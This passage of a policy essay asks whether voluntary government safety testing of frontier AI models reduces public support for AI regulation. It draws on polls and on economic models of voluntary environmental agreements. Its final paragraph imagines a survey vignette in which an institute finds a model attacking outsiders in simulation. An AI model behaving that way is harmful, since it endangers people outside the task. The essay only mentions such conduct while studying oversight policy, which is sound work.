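In the closest AI experiment, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidising the adoption of AI-enabled technology. Reassurance can therefore change opinion on AI regulation, but telling people that AI helps the environment is very different from telling them that a public body has tested it.

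Reassurance about oversight might work in a similar way. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people's support for legal requirements correlates strongly with whether they consider existing rules adequate. If voters count an institute's tests as part of the existing rules, testing could reduce their demand for new ones. But people may also judge the current rules more harshly because they already want a new law.

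Polls suggest that voluntary testing has not satisfied most Americans. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), 65% preferred required government review of the most capable models and 22% preferred voluntary review. The institute campaigns on AI safety, and its question made respondents choose between two options, which tends to make opinions look firmer than they are. But demand for regulation was also strong in an ordinary commercial poll, YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), in which half of respondents wanted AI to be "much more regulated" and another 21% somewhat more regulated.

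The AI Policy Institute also found that support for a strict measure depends on the alternative. In *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% of voters would ban a local data centre rather than allow one with no AI-specific rules. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. The pattern resembles the carbon tax results, except that the milder option here was also a binding rule.

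Americans also distrust the companies' motives. Only 9.1% of respondents in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) thought companies that propose AI regulations mainly want to protect the public. A promise from OpenAI or Meta may therefore reassure few people, while tests by a government institute may reassure more because the company does not run them. If so, experiments on companies' own measures would underestimate how much government testing weakens demand for law.

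*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, gives some reason to doubt this. Neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government was significantly associated with support for AI regulation, but people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. On average, respondents preferred government authority over AI to self-regulation, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. Results from American voters may not apply in those countries.

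### The threat of law as a reason to volunteer

Companies often adopt voluntary measures because they expect something worse if they don't, such as a new law or tougher enforcement of an existing one.

Suppose a law would cost a company 100 and has a 60% chance of passing. The company's expected loss is 60, so it should accept any voluntary deal that costs less than 60 and removes the threat of the law. If the chance is only 10%, it should refuse any deal that costs more than 10.

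Segerson and Miceli modelled this kind of bargain between regulators and polluters in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997) and *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). In the 1997 paper, a regulator and a single company can always find a deal that benefits both. How much pollution the company agrees to cut depends on how likely legislation is. If legislation is likely enough, the deal may achieve as much as the best possible law would, but this isn't guaranteed.

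A voluntary agreement is harder to reach with an industry of several companies, because each may hope that its competitors will do enough to prevent legislation. If too many of them wait, there is no agreement. In AI, a developer that stays out of testing can benefit when its competitors' cooperation reduces pressure for a law.

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) treat citizens who might campaign for a law as the threat that companies respond to. Organising a campaign takes time and money, so citizens campaign only if a law would improve enough on what they already have. Companies can prevent the campaign by giving citizens part of what they want. In data on releases of toxic chemicals, Maxwell and colleagues found that companies cut their releases when membership of conservation groups grew. The researchers took this growth as a sign that regulation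 was becoming more likely. But larger conservation groups can also organise boycotts or embarrass a local factory, so fear of a new law may not explain the whole reduction.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation*, by Egorov and Harstad, models a company that faces both activist boycotts and possible public regulation. The company restrains itself to prevent regulation, while activists start and continue boycotts to make regulation more likely. A voluntary measure therefore does not necessarily end the activists' campaign.

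### Why a stronger threat can produce less voluntary action

*Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) shows that companies do not always do more voluntarily when a law becomes more likely.

In the model, cutting pollution by *z* gives the public a benefit of *z* and costs industry *z*². The best law would require a cut of ½, where the benefit exceeds the cost by the most. Industry moves first and may make a voluntary cut, *V*. An environmental group then decides whether to pay *k* for a campaign. If it does, the law passes with probability *p*.

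The group gains ½ − *V* if the law passes, so it campaigns only if *p*(½ − *V*) is greater than *k*. To prevent the campaign, industry must make a voluntary cut of at least ½ − *k*/*p*. If industry does nothing and the group campaigns, industry's expected cost is *p*/4, the probability of the law multiplied by the cost of obeying it. The table shows the results for a campaign that costs 0.05.

| Chance that the law passes | Voluntary cut needed | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
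|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Make the cut |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.125 | Do nothing |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.198 | 0.225 | Make the cut |

If the law has a 15% chance of passing, a small concession satisfies the group. At 50%, the group wants nearly as much as the law would give it, and industry prefers to take its even chance of avoiding the law altogether. At 90%, industry will almost certainly have to act anyway, so it saves a little by offering slightly less than the law would require.

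A government therefore can't assume that a stronger threat of law will always produce more voluntary cooperation. AI developers may volunteer while a law is unlikely, because a small offer is enough, and become less willing as the law becomes more likely. But if the chance of a law in this example fell below 10%, the group would not campaign, and industry would have no reason to offer anything.

In this model, voluntary action never leaves the environmental group worse off, because the group can still campaign and refrains only if the voluntary cut satisfies it. This result depends on the group knowing what the cut is worth. Respondents in the carbon tax experiments generally believed, wrongly, that the green default would reduce pollution at least as well as the tax. People have even less information for judging AI testing, because many of the results are confidential.

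Other models are less favourable to voluntary agreements. Glachant (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, lets the probability of a law depend on lobbying. A company that can reduce the threat by lobbying needs to offer less in an agreement. Hansen (1997), in *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements*, warns that an agreement can raise companies' costs and reduce social welfare.

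### When testing makes a law less likely, or more

A hypothetical example shows how the public can lose from an industry offer that does some good. A law would cost the AI industry 100 and has a 60% chance of passing. If the industry offers its models for testing, at a cost of 15, the law's chance of passing falls to 30%. The offer lowers the industry's expected cost from 60 to 45 (15 for the tests plus a 30% chance of paying 100), so the industry makes it.

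The law would bring the public a benefit of 80, and tests without a law would bring 25. Before the offer, the law has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected benefit is 48. After the offer, there is a 30% chance of the law and a 70% chance of tests alone, so the expected benefit falls to 41.5. The public would gain from the offer only if the tests alone were worth more than about 34.

That calculation assumes that the law's benefit of 80 already includes the benefit of testing. If the tests added 25 whether or not the law passed, the public's expected benefit would be 49, slightly more than before the offer. Anyone who claims that voluntary testing deprives the public of a better law has to decide which assumption is closer to the truth.

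Findings could also make the law more likely. If testing raised its chance to 70%, the public's expected benefit would rise to 63.5, but industry's expected cost would rise to 85, so industry would not volunteer for testing. With these numbers, an industry that cares only about the law would not volunteer unless it expected testing to cut the law's chances by more than 15 percentage points. Companies that also want government contracts or free expert advice might accept a smaller cut, or even a modest increase.

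In reality, nobody knows beforehand what the tests will find. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the models are dangerous, and that the tests reliably reveal it. An alarming result raises the chance of a law to 80%, while a reassuring one lowers it to 20%. The overall chance of a law is then 32%, and industry still volunteers, at an expected cost of 47.

A law is also worth more if the models are dangerous. If its benefit is 240 in that case and 40 otherwise, the average is still 80, but the public's expected benefit is now 61.8, well above the original 48. The law is only about half as likely as before, but legislators now pass it mainly when it's most useful.

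This gain depends on legislators learning the results. If the findings stay secret and the chance of a law is 20% whatever the testers discover, the public's expected benefit falls to 36.

| Situation | Chance of a law | Industry's expected cost | Public's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 60% | 60 | 48 |
| Tests make a law less likely | 30% | 45 | 41.5 |
| Tests make a law more likely | 70% | 85 | 63.5 |
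| Legislators respond to the findings | 32% | 47 | 61.8 |
| The findings stay secret | 20% | 35 | 36 |

Keeping the findings secret is best for industry and worst for the public. A company might therefore make confidentiality a condition of access for reasons unrelated to security. A government that needs the company's consent would find that condition hard to refuse.

### Programmes that a public body runs

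The main gap in this research is that most of it concerns measures companies take themselves, whereas AISI and CAISI are public bodies. The carbon tax experiments concerned a government policy, but one that produced no new information about the danger. A testing institute does produce such information, so it can alarm people as well as reassure them, sometimes in the same report.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) describes voluntary schemes in which the government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. AISI offers developers something quite close to this. Earlier models had treated such schemes as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. Lyon's more general model also allows for a government that uses a scheme like this, though it is a weak tool, because political opposition has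 made a tax impossible. The scheme then results from the absence of a law rather than causing it. A country could therefore have voluntary testing and no AI law even if testing had never weakened support for one.

A voluntary programme can also affect how officials enforce existing laws. Innes and Sam (2008) studied the 33/50 programme, in which the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to reduce their releases of certain toxic chemicals by 33% and later by 50%. They found that regulators inspected participating companies less often. This could be a sensible use of inspectors if the participants polluted less. Companies often obey environmental rules even though fines are low and infrequent. One explanation, from earlier work that Innes and Sam discuss, is that regulators concentrate on the worst offenders, so the others behave well to avoid attention. The European Commission's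 lighter treatment of AI developers that sign its code of practice follows a similar logic.

Governments can also decide in advance when a voluntary scheme has failed. *Voluntary vs. Mandatory Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control* (Segerson, 1998) examined a policy in which the government shares the cost of farmers' voluntary efforts to reduce water pollution, but can impose mandatory controls or taxes if water quality misses a stated target. An AI version might make access compulsory if any major developer released a frontier model without giving the institute an agreed period to test it. Britain had no such trigger when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

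Water quality is easier to measure than the safety of a frontier model, so a trigger based on access would probably work better than one based on test results. A company could still meet the access condition by handing over a model with little documentation.

Researchers could easily design an experiment on how government testing of AI models affects support for a law. They could tell one group of respondents only that a public institute tests frontier models before release. They could tell a second group that the institute had also found a model attacking outsiders in simulation, and that the company was free to release it anyway. A comparison group would hear nothing about testing. If support for a law fell in the first group but rose in the second, the political effect of testing would depend largely on what the institute was allowed to publish.
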